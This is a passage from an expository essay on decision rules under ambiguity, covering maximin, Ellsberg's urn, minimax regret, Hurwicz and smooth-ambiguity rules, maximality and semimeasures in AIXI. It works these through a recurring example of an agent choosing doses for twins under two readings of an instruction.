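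One could instead treat 0.503 as a degree of resemblance, so that standing in the middle satisfies about half the goal. The middle square would then have a single value of 0.503, and even a cautious agent would prefer it to the gamble. De Blanc's formula fits both interpretations because it gives the same number for a half-satisfied goal as for an even chance of a fully satisfied one.

The difference would show if the agent faced the choice a hundred times. The gamble would succeed about forty times. If the middle square half satisfies the goal, choosing it every time would be worth about fifty successes. But if the middle square either is the old second square or isn't, the answer is the same each time, so the agent would succeed all hundred times or never.

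## Choosing by the worst reading

Maximin needs no weights because it compares acts only by their worst values. For Eva, these are −17 for the full dose to x (act a), 29 for half a dose each (b), 5 for the full dose to y (c) and 6 for the large dose to x and small one to y (d). Maximin therefore picks b, which an averaging agent wouldn't pick at any weight. Anyone who recommends b has to explain how an agent can choose reasonably without acting as if it had weights. Such explanations usually start with Ellsberg's urn.

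### What people do with the urn

Ellsberg's urn held 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones in unknown proportion. He asked people to choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The most common answers are I and IV, and no probabilities fit both. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, choosing I requires r > b, while choosing IV requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. This contradiction remains even if people distrust the stated number of red balls. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so Savage's P2 requires anyone who chooses I to choose III as well.

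The answers make sense for someone who compares each bet's lowest chance of winning. If anywhere from none to all of the 60 balls could be black, the lowest chances are 1/3 for I, 0 for II, 1/3 for III and 2/3 for IV. Comparing only the worst payoffs wouldn't explain the answers, because every bet pays $0 at worst and someone who chose that way would be indifferent throughout.

Ellsberg questioned people informally, and those who stood by their answers after thinking again included Savage himself. Later experiments have generally found that most people choose as Ellsberg predicted when they stand to gain. But some have found that most people prefer the ambiguous bet when they stand to lose, so people have no general habit of assuming the worst.

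People also treat different kinds of ignorance differently. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023) found this in three groups of subjects, after separately measuring attitudes to risk within a known model, to ambiguity about which of several models is correct, and to the possibility that none of them is. A policymaker with several climate models, each with its own probabilities for long-term warming, faces all three. In a 2018 version of the study, people's attitude to doubt about the whole list of models fell between their attitudes to ambiguity among the models and to Ellsberg's kind of urn. Eva's two readings are most like a choice between listed models, so people's caution about the urn may not predict how they would treat her.

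The common answers may also be a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that people are used to bets where somebody else can influence the odds, as when they buy a used car. They are sensibly cautious in those bets, and they carry that caution over to experiments where nobody can change the contents of the urn. Maximin treats the probabilities as if an opponent chose them after seeing the agent's act. No opponent decides which twin is Eva, so on this account the urn experiments don't support giving her half a dose.

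### The theorem behind maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard foundation, and the published version followed in 1989. Their agent has a utility function u and a credal set C, and chooses the act g with the highest value of

V(g) = min over p in C of [ p(E₁)·u(x₁) + p(E₂)·u(x₂) + … + p(Eₙ)·u(xₙ) ]

The agent calculates the act's expected utility under every probability distribution in C and keeps the lowest result. If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility.

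Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler start from preferences between acts. They allow acts to be mixed: a half-and-half mixture of two acts gives the agent, in every state of the world, an even chance of either act's outcome. Their six axioms are:

- **Order.** The agent can compare any two acts, and if it prefers f to g and g to h, it prefers f to h.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
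- **Monotonicity.** If f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every state, f is at least as good as g.
- **Non-degeneracy.** The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- **Certainty independence.** If the agent prefers f to g, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an act that has the same outcome in every state. The reverse also holds.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

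The last two replace the standard independence axiom, which plays the same role here as P2 does in Savage's framework. Independence extends certainty independence to mixtures with any third act, even one whose outcome varies. In the urn example, the formula makes a bet on black and a bet on yellow worth 0 each. A half-and-half mixture of them gives an even chance of the prize whenever the ball is black or yellow, so the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the proportions of black and yellow balls. Independence implies that the mixture is worth no more than either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the improvement hedging. Mixing with a constant outcome can't produce it, so they keep independence for that case.

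They prove that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it chooses by the formula, and that its preferences then determine C uniquely and u up to the choice of zero and unit. The rule is therefore coherent, but the axioms don't determine how cautious an agent should be. An agent that maximises expected utility also satisfies all six, because they allow hedging to help but don't require it to.

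### Whether readings are priors

The formula fits the arithmetic of Eva's case well. The agent gives N a credence of 0.1, just as red has a probability of 1/3 in the urn example. The other 0.9 goes to M, and the agent can split it between M's two readings in any proportion. An act's expected utility is linear in that proportion, so it is lowest when one reading gets all 0.9. The minimum over all possible splits is therefore the minimum over the two readings. Taking the minimum within M first and then weighting M and N by their credences gives the same result, and some learning agents treat each of their hypotheses this way.

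But the set C in the theorem describes an agent's preferences, whereas the readings come from interpreting M. Gilboa and Schmeidler say C can also be understood as the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. Their axioms then support the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, who thought it reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution or doesn't know it. The readings are closer to this version of C, but the axioms still don't require the agent to include a distribution that makes one reading certain. If the agent considers only weights on reading 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest values are 26.2 for a, 29 for b, 26.6 for c and 29.4 for d, so it picks d. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, it picks b again.

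The formula also uses a single utility function in every state. Maximin requires the readings to share a zero as well as a unit, while averaging requires only a shared unit. Adding 100 to every value on reading 1 makes reading 2 the worst for every act, so the maximin choice becomes c, which is worth 59 on reading 2. Adding 100 on reading 2 instead makes the choice a. Neither change would be legitimate here because both columns measure Eva's health. An organisation unsure whether "reduce depression" refers to diagnoses or to symptoms has no such shared measure, so it would have to decide which level on one scale is as bad as a given level on the other.

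### Tossing a coin

Half a dose each is not the most that the agent can secure. Suppose it uses a random device that selects act a one third of the time and act c two thirds of the time. The expected values are

reading 1: (91 + 2 × 5)/3 ≈ 33.7
reading 2: (−17 + 2 × 59)/3 ≈ 33.7

This beats b's 29 on both readings, and no mixture of the four acts has a higher minimum. An averaging agent also gets 33.7 at the weight of 0.47, where a and c tie. The figures match because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best guarantee from randomising equals the value of the best act under the least favourable weights.

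Whether 33.7 is a guarantee depends on the order of the calculation. The sums above average over the device's results on each reading, then take the lower average. An agent could instead take the worst reading for each result, −17 for a and 5 for c, and then average those, which gives about −2.3. Gilboa and Schmeidler use the first order, averaging over the chances within each state, so their mixtures count as hedges.

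Ellsberg saw that tossing a coin could affect his results. In another of his experiments, an urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on has an even chance of winning whatever the ratio, the same chance as betting on an urn known to hold 50 of each. To prevent this strategy, Ellsberg never let people freely choose both the colour and the urn.

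In Eva's case the first calculation seems right at the moment of the toss, because the device has no influence on which twin she is. The agent would be held to −17 or 5 only if an opponent could choose the reading after seeing the result, and there is no such opponent. But after the toss, the agent faces a worst value of −17 if the device selects a, or 5 if it selects c, while half a dose each (b) is still available with a worst value of 29. A maximin agent that reconsiders will therefore switch to b whatever the result, so randomising helps only if the agent can bind itself to follow the device.

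With many patients, the agent can hedge without a randomizing device. Suppose 300 pairs of twins raise the same question, and a single convention for filling in the forms settles it for all of them. If the agent chooses act a for 100 pairs and act c for the other 200, it averages 33.7 on either reading. But if the answer can differ from pair to pair, then in the worst case reading 2 is correct for every pair given a and reading 1 for every pair given c, and the average falls to −2.3.

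### A reading nobody believes

Suppose someone suggests that "Eva" was a code name for the last batch of the drug, which the doctor wanted to save. On this third reading of M, every treatment wastes the batch and is worth −10, while leaving both twins untreated is still worth 0. The table again includes N at its credence of 0.1. The last column gives reading 3 a weight of 1% and splits the rest evenly between the other two readings.

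| Act | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 91 | −17 | −8 | −17 | 36.6 |
| b | 29 | 29 | −7 | −7 | 28.6 |
| c | 5 | 59 | −4 | −4 | 31.6 |
| d | 64.5 | 6 | −7.5 | −7.5 | 34.8 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the agent now leaves both twins untreated, however absurd it finds the new reading, because the rule ignores how plausible each reading is. The new reading barely affects the averaging agent, which still picks a.

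One reply is that such a reading doesn't belong in the set. Ellsberg thought of people as choosing with a set of "reasonable" distributions, which shrinks as they gather evidence. The agent could likewise drop the code-name reading if it doesn't fit the rest of the doctor's instructions. This works for clear cases, but a borderline reading then either determines the choice or has no effect on it, and the agent has to decide whether to include it without using degrees of plausibility.

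A better reply is to use the freedom the theorem leaves in choosing C, and include only distributions that give reading 3 at most 1% of M's credence. Half a dose each is then worth at least 0.99 × 29 − 0.01 × 7 ≈ 28.6, and maximin again selects b. The limit doesn't have to be precise, because b beats leaving the twins untreated for any limit below about 80%. The agent still needs a rough idea of how plausible reading 3 is, but not an exact weight.

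Maximin can also ignore large benefits. If a new treatment kept b's value of 29 on reading 1 but raised its value on reading 2 to 1,000, maximin would rank it equal to b. The axioms allow this tie because monotonicity requires only that the improved act be at least as good. If the new treatment were worth 28.9 on reading 1, maximin would rank it below b. Breaking ties by the second-worst reading would solve the first case but not the second.

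Here too the agent can avoid extreme distributions. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002), every distribution in the set gives some probability to every event that could happen. If every distribution gives each of Eva's two original readings a weight of at least 5%, the new treatment is worth at least 0.95 × 28.9 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 77.5, and the agent chooses it over b. An improvement on any reading now raises an option's value, though perhaps only slightly.

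### Plans that don't survive the news

The most serious objection concerns agents that learn before they act. Epstein and Schneider add a second stage to Ellsberg's urn. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow, but reveals the exact colour only later. The agent thinks between 15 and 45 of the 60 balls are black. After being told whether the ball is yellow, it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set. Its chances of winning are as follows.

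| Bet | Before the news | If the ball is not yellow | If the ball is yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/2 to 5/6 | 2/5 to 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 to 3/5 | 1 |

Before the news, the agent prefers "black or yellow", because its lowest chance of winning is 2/3, against 1/2 for "red or yellow". If the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it prefers "red or yellow", whose lowest chance is now 2/5, against 1/3 for "black or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets win. So the agent prefers "black or yellow" now, even though it knows that it won't prefer that bet after the news, whatever the news is. Black and yellow hedge each other, because fewer black balls mean more yellow ones. Ruling out yellow removes this hedge, so the preference reverses.

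Epstein and Schneider show that such reversals disappear if the set is rectangular, which means that combining the probabilities of the news from one distribution in the set with the probabilities after the news from another always gives a distribution in the set. The original set is not rectangular. The probability that the ball is not yellow ranges from 1/2 to 5/6, and the probability of red once yellow is ruled out ranges from 2/5 to 2/3, but the number of black balls determines both. If 45 balls are black, for example, the probabilities are 5/6 and 2/5.

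The repair is to add the missing combinations, such as 5/6 with 2/3. The lowest chances before the news are then

red or yellow: 1/6 + 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/2
black or yellow: 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9

The agent now prefers "red or yellow" both before and after it learns that the ball is not yellow, so its preference no longer reverses. But it has given up the choice that motivated the theory. It also acts as if the urn could hold as few as 18 red balls or as many as 50, although it knows there are 30.

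Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this example. They distinguish the distributions an agent thinks possible from those it uses to choose, because the second set also reflects its reasoning about its later choices. Rectangular sets are more natural when an agent describes a process one step at a time, such as a quantity that rises or falls by one unit each period, where the chance of a rise is known only to lie in some range. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that learning that a ball is not yellow is nothing unusual, and that a theory of rational choice should cover it.

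Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn and when. The agent in Eva's case has no difficulty if it first learns whether M is true. Suppose instead that it finds a record naming x as Eva, and that under N the record was equally likely to name either girl. One distribution in the agent's set assigned all of M's credence to reading 2, so on that distribution the record refutes M and N's credence rises to 1. Act a is then worth only 10 at worst and b is worth 20, so maximin still picks b, half a dose each. Although the record settles who Eva is if M is true, the agent gains nothing from it.

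If the weight on reading 1 were limited to between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent's credence in M would stay between about 0.88 and 0.92, and the agent would switch to a. Alternatively, the agent could use the record to settle what M implies about Eva and leave its credence in M at 0.9. It would then treat the readings as interpretations of M, with no set of priors over them to update.

### Paying not to know

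An agent that foresees a reversal may refuse free information. Suppose the prize in the two-stage urn is worth 100. If the agent must choose before the news, it takes "black or yellow", which is worth 66.7. It knows that if it hears the news first, it will bet on red whenever the ball is not yellow. That amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which it currently values at 50. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 16.7 to avoid hearing the news.

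Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this agent to a statistician who chooses not to look at the available data. An agent that doesn't foresee the reversal does even worse. It might pay a fee of 1 to choose after the news, planning to bet on black, and then switch to red. It would end up with "red or yellow" minus the fee, though it could have had the same bet for free.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, agrees that the second agent is irrational but defends the first. He argues that a theory can combine any two of three features: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and consequentialism, which means that choices depend only on what can still happen. An agent that gives up dynamic consistency has a reason to refuse the news. Hearing it would give the agent more information, but would also leave the decision to a later self with different preferences. The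 agent can therefore refuse the news without disliking information, because it values commitment more.

To separate the two, Siniscalchi changes the example. Without the news, the agent can choose only "red or yellow", worth 50, or black alone, worth 16.7. With the news, it can choose again after either report. If it could bind itself to bet on black when the ball is not yellow and on yellow when it is, it would have "black or yellow", worth 66.7, so the news would be worth 16.7. If it can't bind itself, it will bet on red when the ball is not yellow and end up with 50 again, so the lack of commitment exactly cancels the value of the news.

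This answers the charge of incoherence. Siniscalchi assumes that the agent has already reflected on its preferences and kept them, so it makes sense to ask how it should act on them. But an agent still deciding which rule to adopt can count the need for commitment as a disadvantage of maximin, since an averaging agent that updates by Bayes' rule has no such need.

The agent could keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism instead. Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) changes how the agent updates so that it carries out its original plan. In the two-stage urn, it could discard every distribution with fewer than 20 black balls when it learns that the ball is not yellow. Betting on black would then be no worse than betting on red. But learning that the ball is not yellow gives the agent no reason to think that the urn holds at least 20 black balls.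 It discards those distributions only because keeping them would make it abandon its plan.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that such an agent can let money it has already spent affect its choices. Suppose the agent can bet on red or black to win 10, and before learning whether the ball is yellow, it can pay a fee to win 10 on yellow as well. At a fee of 3, paying and planning to bet on black is worth 6.7 − 3 = 3.7, while refusing and betting on red is worth 3.3, so the agent pays and bets on black if the ball is not yellow. At a fee of 4, it refuses and bets on red. In both cases it knows the same things about the ball when it bets, and it cannot recover any fee it has paid. Siniscalchi replies that this is what giving up consequentialism involves, though he shares some of the misgivings about it.

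In a later reply, *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, Hill (2020) questions whether there is a conflict at all. He argues that consistency should apply only to the news an agent actually expects. His example is an investor in a drug company that is running trials. She may expect a report on whether the drug performed badly, a full report, or no report. Her choice today is therefore not a plan specifically for learning that the drug didn't perform badly, so having a different preference after learning that doesn't contradict it. According to Hill, an agent refuses information only when accepting it would compromise other information it expected to receive.

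Hill's argument helps least when the agent knows exactly what it will be told. He proves that a consistent agent must then have a rectangular set, so it doesn't make Ellsberg's choices. In the two-stage urn, this is again the agent that allows for 50 red balls when it knows there are 30.

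## Rules between averaging and maximin

With N included, the full dose to x (act a) is worth 91 on reading 1 and −17 on reading 2. Half a dose each (b) is worth 29 on both, the full dose to y (c) is worth 5 and 59, and the large dose to x with a small one to y (d) is worth 64.5 and 6. Averaging picks a or c, depending on the weights, and maximin over the two readings picks b. Neither picks d, although d does well on one reading and does no harm on the other. Several rules that combine caution with some weight on the better outcomes pick d.

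### Regret

Minimax regret chooses the act g whose largest shortfall, R(g), is smallest:

R(g) = max over i of [ max over h of Vᵢ(h) − Vᵢ(g) ]

where i ranges over the readings and h over the available acts. Savage, who gave averaging its best-known defence, also proposed this rule, as a less pessimistic version of Wald's. The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent could also give y a double dose (act f), worth −40 on reading 1 and 75 on reading 2.

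| Act | Shortfall on reading 1 | Shortfall on reading 2 | Largest | Largest if f is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| b | 62 | 30 | 62 | 62 |
| c | 86 | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| d | 26.5 | 53 | 53 | 69 |

The agent picks d from the original four acts. Once f is available it picks b, even though f has a largest shortfall of 131 and the agent would never choose it. Adding f gives the agent no information about who Eva is or what the other treatments would do for her, though one can defend the switch by saying that regret concerns missed opportunities and f adds one.

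In other respects the rule is more robust than maximin. Adding 100 to every value on one reading leaves the shortfalls unchanged, so the readings need a common unit but not a common zero. The far-fetched reading on which "Eva" was a code name for the drug also no longer determines the choice. All four treatments fall short by 8 or less on that reading, so the agent still picks d, whereas maximin would leave both twins untreated. But an equally far-fetched reading with enormous stakes could determine the choice, because the rule ignores plausibility.

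### Weighting the best and worst cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between an act's best and worst values:

H(g) = α × (worst value of g) + (1 − α) × (best value of g)

An agent with α = 1 follows maximin, and one with α = 0 looks only at the best case. The four acts are worth

a: 91 − 108α
b: 29
c: 59 − 54α
d: 64.5 − 58.5α

The agent picks a when α is below about 0.54, d between there and about 0.61, and b above that. It never picks c.

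The rule differs from averaging because the weight α goes to reading 2 when the agent evaluates a or d, but to reading 1 when it evaluates c, which is how d can come first. The rule also uses only an act's highest and lowest values, so an act worth 50 on ten readings and 0 on one scores the same as an act worth 50 on one reading and 0 on ten.

### Flattening the scale

The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) uses every reading. The agent gives each reading a weight, as in averaging, but passes each value through an increasing function φ before adding them up:

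S(g) = w₁·φ(V₁(g)) + w₂·φ(V₂(g)) + … + wₙ·φ(Vₙ(g))

If φ is a straight line, this is averaging. If φ flattens as values rise, a loss on one reading counts for more than an equal gain on another, and the agent becomes cautious. This caution is separate from the agent's attitude to ordinary risk, which is already in the utilities. A convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−θx), where a larger θ means more curvature. The table weights the two readings equally and converts each result back into the sure value the agent would consider equally good.

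| θ | a | b | c | d | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | 37 | 29 | 32 | 35.3 | a |
| 0.001 | 35.5 | 29 | 31.6 | 34.8 | a |
| 0.01 | 23.1 | 29 | 28.4 | 31.0 | d |
| 0.1 | −10.1 | 29 | 11.9 | 12.9 | b |
| Limit as θ grows (maximin) | −17 | 29 | 5 | 6 | b |

The agent can be very cautious here without letting the code-name reading determine its choice. With θ = 0.1 and a weight of 1% on that reading, giving each twin half a dose is still worth about 26, compared with 0 for leaving them untreated. But the agent again needs weights, which are hard to find, and it also needs a value for θ.

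If φ is the logarithm and the weights are equal, the agent maximises the sum of the logarithms of an act's values. This rule has been suggested as an option for AI systems that are unsure which of several targets they should pursue. Unlike a maximin agent, such a system would take every improvement on one target that made it do no worse on the others. There could be too many possible targets to manage, though a system that can plan already handles a vast number of possible plans.

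Another advantage of the logarithm is that the readings don't need a common unit, because doubling every value on one reading adds the same amount, log 2, to every act's total. An organisation that has to reduce depression would not need to decide how many diagnoses are worth one point on a severity scale. But the logarithm exists only for positive numbers, so each scale needs a zero below all the values that the agent will consider. In Eva's case, the agent picks b if the zero is at −20, d if it is at −100, and a if it is at −1,000. Since the logarithm falls without limit as a value approaches zero, choosing the zero amounts to making a value judgement, which the model doesn't supply, about how bad an outcome must be before no gain on another reading could make up for it.

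### Paying to worry about other models

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent arrived at a similar formula from a different worry, that the agent's own probabilities may be wrong. Their agent has a reference distribution q but considers other distributions too, at a cost that grows with their distance from q:

P(g) = min over p of [ expected value of g under p + λ·D(p ‖ q) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare models. When λ is large, distributions far from q hardly matter and the agent nearly maximises expected value under q. When λ is small, the agent also guards against distributions far from q, so its choices come close to maximin.

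Suppose q gives Eva's two readings equal weights and λ is 100. For act d, the minimum occurs when reading 2 has a weight of about 64%. At that weight, d is worth 26.9 and the penalty adds 4.1, for a total of 31.0. The table shows the same value for θ = 0.01, and the two values are always equal when θ = 1/λ. An agent that trusts its weights and dislikes ambiguity can therefore make the same choices as one that doubts its weights.

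Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend the approach to an agent that takes a set of models seriously. Models in the set carry no penalty, and any other distribution carries a penalty of λ times its divergence from the nearest model in the set. A very large λ gives maximin over the set. With a smaller λ, the agent also guards against the possibility that every model in the set is wrong.

For example, suppose the set contains every way of dividing M's credence of 0.9 between its two readings, with N fixed at 0.1. A new drug is worth 35 on both readings of M and −15 on N, so its expected value is 30. An agent using maximin prefers it to half a dose each, which it values at 29. But an agent with λ = 20 values the drug at only 20 and half a dose each at 28.7, because it allows for the possibility that N is more likely than it thought. A third model that this agent has never thought of still has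 no influence on its choice, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives some probability to a possibility that all the agent's models rule out.

### Rules that only narrow the options

All these rules except minimax regret need a number that the evidence doesn't provide. Minimax regret instead makes the choice between two acts depend on which other acts are available. An agent could do without such a number by using its credal set only to rule acts out.

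E-admissibility keeps an act if it has the highest expected value on at least one distribution in the set. If the set allows any weight on reading 1, this keeps a, which is best when the weight is above 0.47, and c, which is best when it is below. The philosopher Isaac Levi adds a second step, choosing the remaining act with the best worst case. For Eva that is c, with a worst value of 5, because the first step removed b. If partial evidence limits the weight to between 0.6 and 0.8, only a remains after the first step.

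Maximality is more permissive. It rules out an act only if a single alternative has a higher expected value on every distribution in the set. It rules out leaving the twins untreated, since half a dose each is better on both readings, but it keeps all four treatments because none is better than another on both readings.

The difference between the rules disappears if the agent can use a random device. The mixture of a and c that is worth 33.7 on both readings beats b. Choosing a with probability 69.3% and c otherwise is worth 64.6 on reading 1 and 6.3 on reading 2, which narrowly beats d. When these mixtures are available, maximality removes b and d as well. *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley 2026) relies on a general result of this kind, which goes back to a 1984 paper by David Pearce. If the set of distributions is closed and convex and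 there are finitely many unmixed acts, any act that isn't best on at least one distribution in the set is worse than some mixture on every distribution in the set.

In Thornley's example, an agent has no idea whether a claim is true, so its probabilities for the claim run from below 1% to above 99%. It can take a bet that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, take a bet that saves 100 if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither bet is better than saving one life on every distribution, so maximality permits saving just one. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets saves 50 lives in expectation on every distribution. Thornley concludes that saving the one life is wrong, and that any act that is the sole best on some distribution is permissible.

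### Picking a reading and keeping to it

An agent left with a and c must still act. Under a rule that Williams takes from Brian Weatherson and calls Caprice, the agent may act on any one resolution of the question. Outside the Cabinet, Alpha may therefore invest, as if he will be Omega, or refuse, as if he won't. Williams adds that Alpha should choose at random, giving each act a probability equal to the share of resolutions that favour it.

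This can leave Alpha worse off whoever he is if the broker returns. Suppose Alpha has invested, and the broker now offers him half his money back if he cancels Omega's fortune. Cancelling is worth 5 if Alpha is Omega and −95 if he is not, while keeping the investment is worth 100 and −100 respectively, so each choice is again best on one resolution. But investing and then cancelling leaves Alpha 5 worse off than refusing at the start, whether or not he is Omega. If he decided by a fair coin flip each time, he would do this a quarter of the time.

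Williams therefore makes earlier choices constrain later ones. Alpha keeps a list of resolutions, and whenever he acts, he strikes off those on which the act was not best. Investing strikes off the resolution on which he is not Omega, so he must then decline the broker's second offer. The same would apply to an agent treating Eva over two visits. If it gave x the first half of a full dose, it could not give y the other half on the next visit, an outcome that neither reading favours.

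The philosopher Sarah Moss objects to this kind of binding in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015). She compares the agent to someone in a moral dilemma, who may identify with one side, act on it, and later change their mind without being irrational. On her view, Alpha could sincerely invest, then change his mind and sincerely cancel. This seems right as a description of how people live with hard choices, but it is less persuasive as advice, because Alpha can foresee that changing his mind will leave him with less than refusing would have, and he has learned nothing new about who he is.

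People's behaviour gives each side some support. Someone asked to classify a row of colour patches that shade from red to orange feels pressure to keep answering "red", as they would if their earlier answers bound them. But once they switch, they often go back and relabel the last few patches they called "red", and Williams accepts that it isn't obvious how his model could accommodate this.

Adam Elga found a further difficulty. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a payment worth 1 to decide five minutes later, which looks like free money. But if Alpha expects to choose at random, waiting is worth 56 if he is Omega, compared with 100 for investing now, and −94 if he isn't, compared with −90 for refusing now. Waiting is best on neither resolution, so Caprice appears to forbid it. One of Williams's replies is that each resolution comes with a complete plan for the future, and every such plan begins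 by taking the money. Another, which he finds attractive but doesn't insist on, is that people can make up their minds by acting, so an Alpha who invests comes to believe that he is Omega. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* extends this idea to moral choices, such as how to vote when what you said to a candidate at a party was a borderline case of a promise.

Neither reply allows Alpha to hedge. Leaving the decision to a coin toss for the same small payment is still worth 56 and −94, and no later choice could improve those figures. Williams also excludes compromises that E-admissibility would keep, because his set contains only the resolutions themselves, not weighted mixtures of them. If a further treatment were worth 50 to Eva on either reading, it would be best at any weight between about 0.17 and 0.62, so an agent with a full credal set could choose it. An agent following Caprice could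 not, since a is better on reading 1 and c is better on reading 2. Ruling out the treatment may be reasonable when nothing settles who Eva is, but it is hard to justify when a missing record would settle it.

### Whether enough guidance is left

In August 2026, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, debated narrowing rules. Anthony DiGiovanni had argued that we understand the long-run consequences of our acts so poorly that no act is better than another on every distribution we should take seriously. Under maximality, impartial concern for those consequences then never favours one act over another. According to Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026), a competition for critiques of this argument drew 76 essays, and Thornley's won first prize.

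Some critics think maximality discards too much information. *A note against the maximality rule* considers someone who puts the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe at 0.45 to 0.65. Maximality permits this person to support the pause, oppose it or do neither, just as if the odds were even. The rule uses only the two ends of the range, so it makes no difference that most of the range favours the pause.

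Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, argued that preference should come in degrees. Vinding's sample formula takes the midpoint of each act's range of expected values, subtracts one midpoint from the other, and divides by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For Eva, a is better than b to a degree of 8/54, or about 0.15, and better than d to a degree of only 0.02. Ranking acts by their midpoints is Hurwicz's rule with α at one half, so it also ignores everything between the extremes.

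Its ranking can also change because of consequences that are the same for every act, a defect that one of the judges pointed out in *Results*. Suppose that if the code-name reading is true, another patient will recover whatever the agent does, which adds 100 to every act on that reading. The midpoint for a rises only from 37 to 37.5, but the midpoint for b rises from 11 to 61. The agent then switches from a full dose for x to half a dose each because of a recovery that it can't affect.

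Thornley accepts DiGiovanni's imprecise probabilities but argues that they still rule out many acts. For example, giving exactly $5 to a charity seems unlikely to be better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01 on any distribution that reflection would support. A reader replied that the three gifts might be equally good, in which case the test excludes nothing. Thornley agreed and proposed asking instead whether reflection could make an act at least joint best of all the available acts, which is much harder to check.

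Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, doubted that an agent should have to prefer the coin toss. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds one of the two bets, and under maximality it has no preference between that bet and the single life. A maximin agent faces a similar problem after randomising between a and c. Enlarging the set of distributions until it is rectangular would remove the conflict, but only by adding distributions in which the coin and the unknown claim are closely linked, and nobody has reason to believe they are.

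The judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. One of them found Thornley's argument neat but thought that being best on one distribution is very weak support for an act, since the same act may be terrible on another. Eva's case supports this objection because the two acts that E-admissibility keeps, a and c, have lower worst-case values than the other two.

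## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Eva's agent can predict everything it will observe, but an incomplete hypothesis gives no probabilities for part of what will happen. An agent can again discard the hypothesis, average over the ways of filling in the missing probabilities, or assume the worst case. Some idealised learning agents cannot avoid this problem, because their hypotheses are bound to include incomplete ones.

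### Programs that stop predicting

AIXI is an idealised agent whose hypotheses are computer programs. Each program takes the history of the agent's actions and observations and calculates probabilities for what comes next. But a program might do this for a thousand steps and then run forever without producing another number. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain that AIXI can't leave such programs out because no algorithm can determine which programs will keep predicting, much as no algorithm can determine in general whether a program will ever finish.

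In ordinary probability theory, the probability of a history equals the total probability of its possible next steps. A program that may stop defines a semimeasure, for which the total can be smaller. If x is a sequence of binary digits, then

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1)

where ν(x) is the probability that the sequence starts with x. The shortfall is called the semimeasure loss.

Suppose a program gives the next digit a probability of 0.5 of being 0 and 0.3 of being 1, and leaves the remaining 0.2 unassigned. An act is worth 10 if the digit is 0 and 4 if it is 1. The value the agent assigns to the act depends on how it treats the missing 0.2.

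Researchers usually treat the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies and receives nothing more. The act is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2. An agent could instead renormalise, scaling 0.5 and 0.3 up to 0.625 and 0.375 so that they add to 1, which makes the act worth 7.75. Renormalising resembles suspending a model, because the agent ignores the program wherever the program makes no prediction.

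Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance. The agent's credal set, called the core, then contains every distribution that gives 0 a probability of at least 0.5 and 1 a probability of at least 0.3. The lowest expected value in this set is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

One can get the same number without listing the distributions, by using the Choquet integral. For an act f whose payoffs are never negative, it is

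∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 upwards

where ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that f pays at least b. The act in the example pays at least 4 whatever the digit is, so the first 4 counts in full. It pays the other 6 only if the digit is 0, so that part counts for half, and the total is 4 + 3 = 7. For semimeasures of this kind, the Choquet integral always equals the minimum over the core. An agent that uses it is therefore following maximin.

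If the act gave no reward when the digit was 1, it would be worth 5 under both death and ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two treatments give the same value whenever the agent adds up discounted rewards drawn from a finite set of nonnegative numbers that includes 0. The worst continuation of the history is then an endless run of zero rewards, which has the same value as death.

### One gamble with three values

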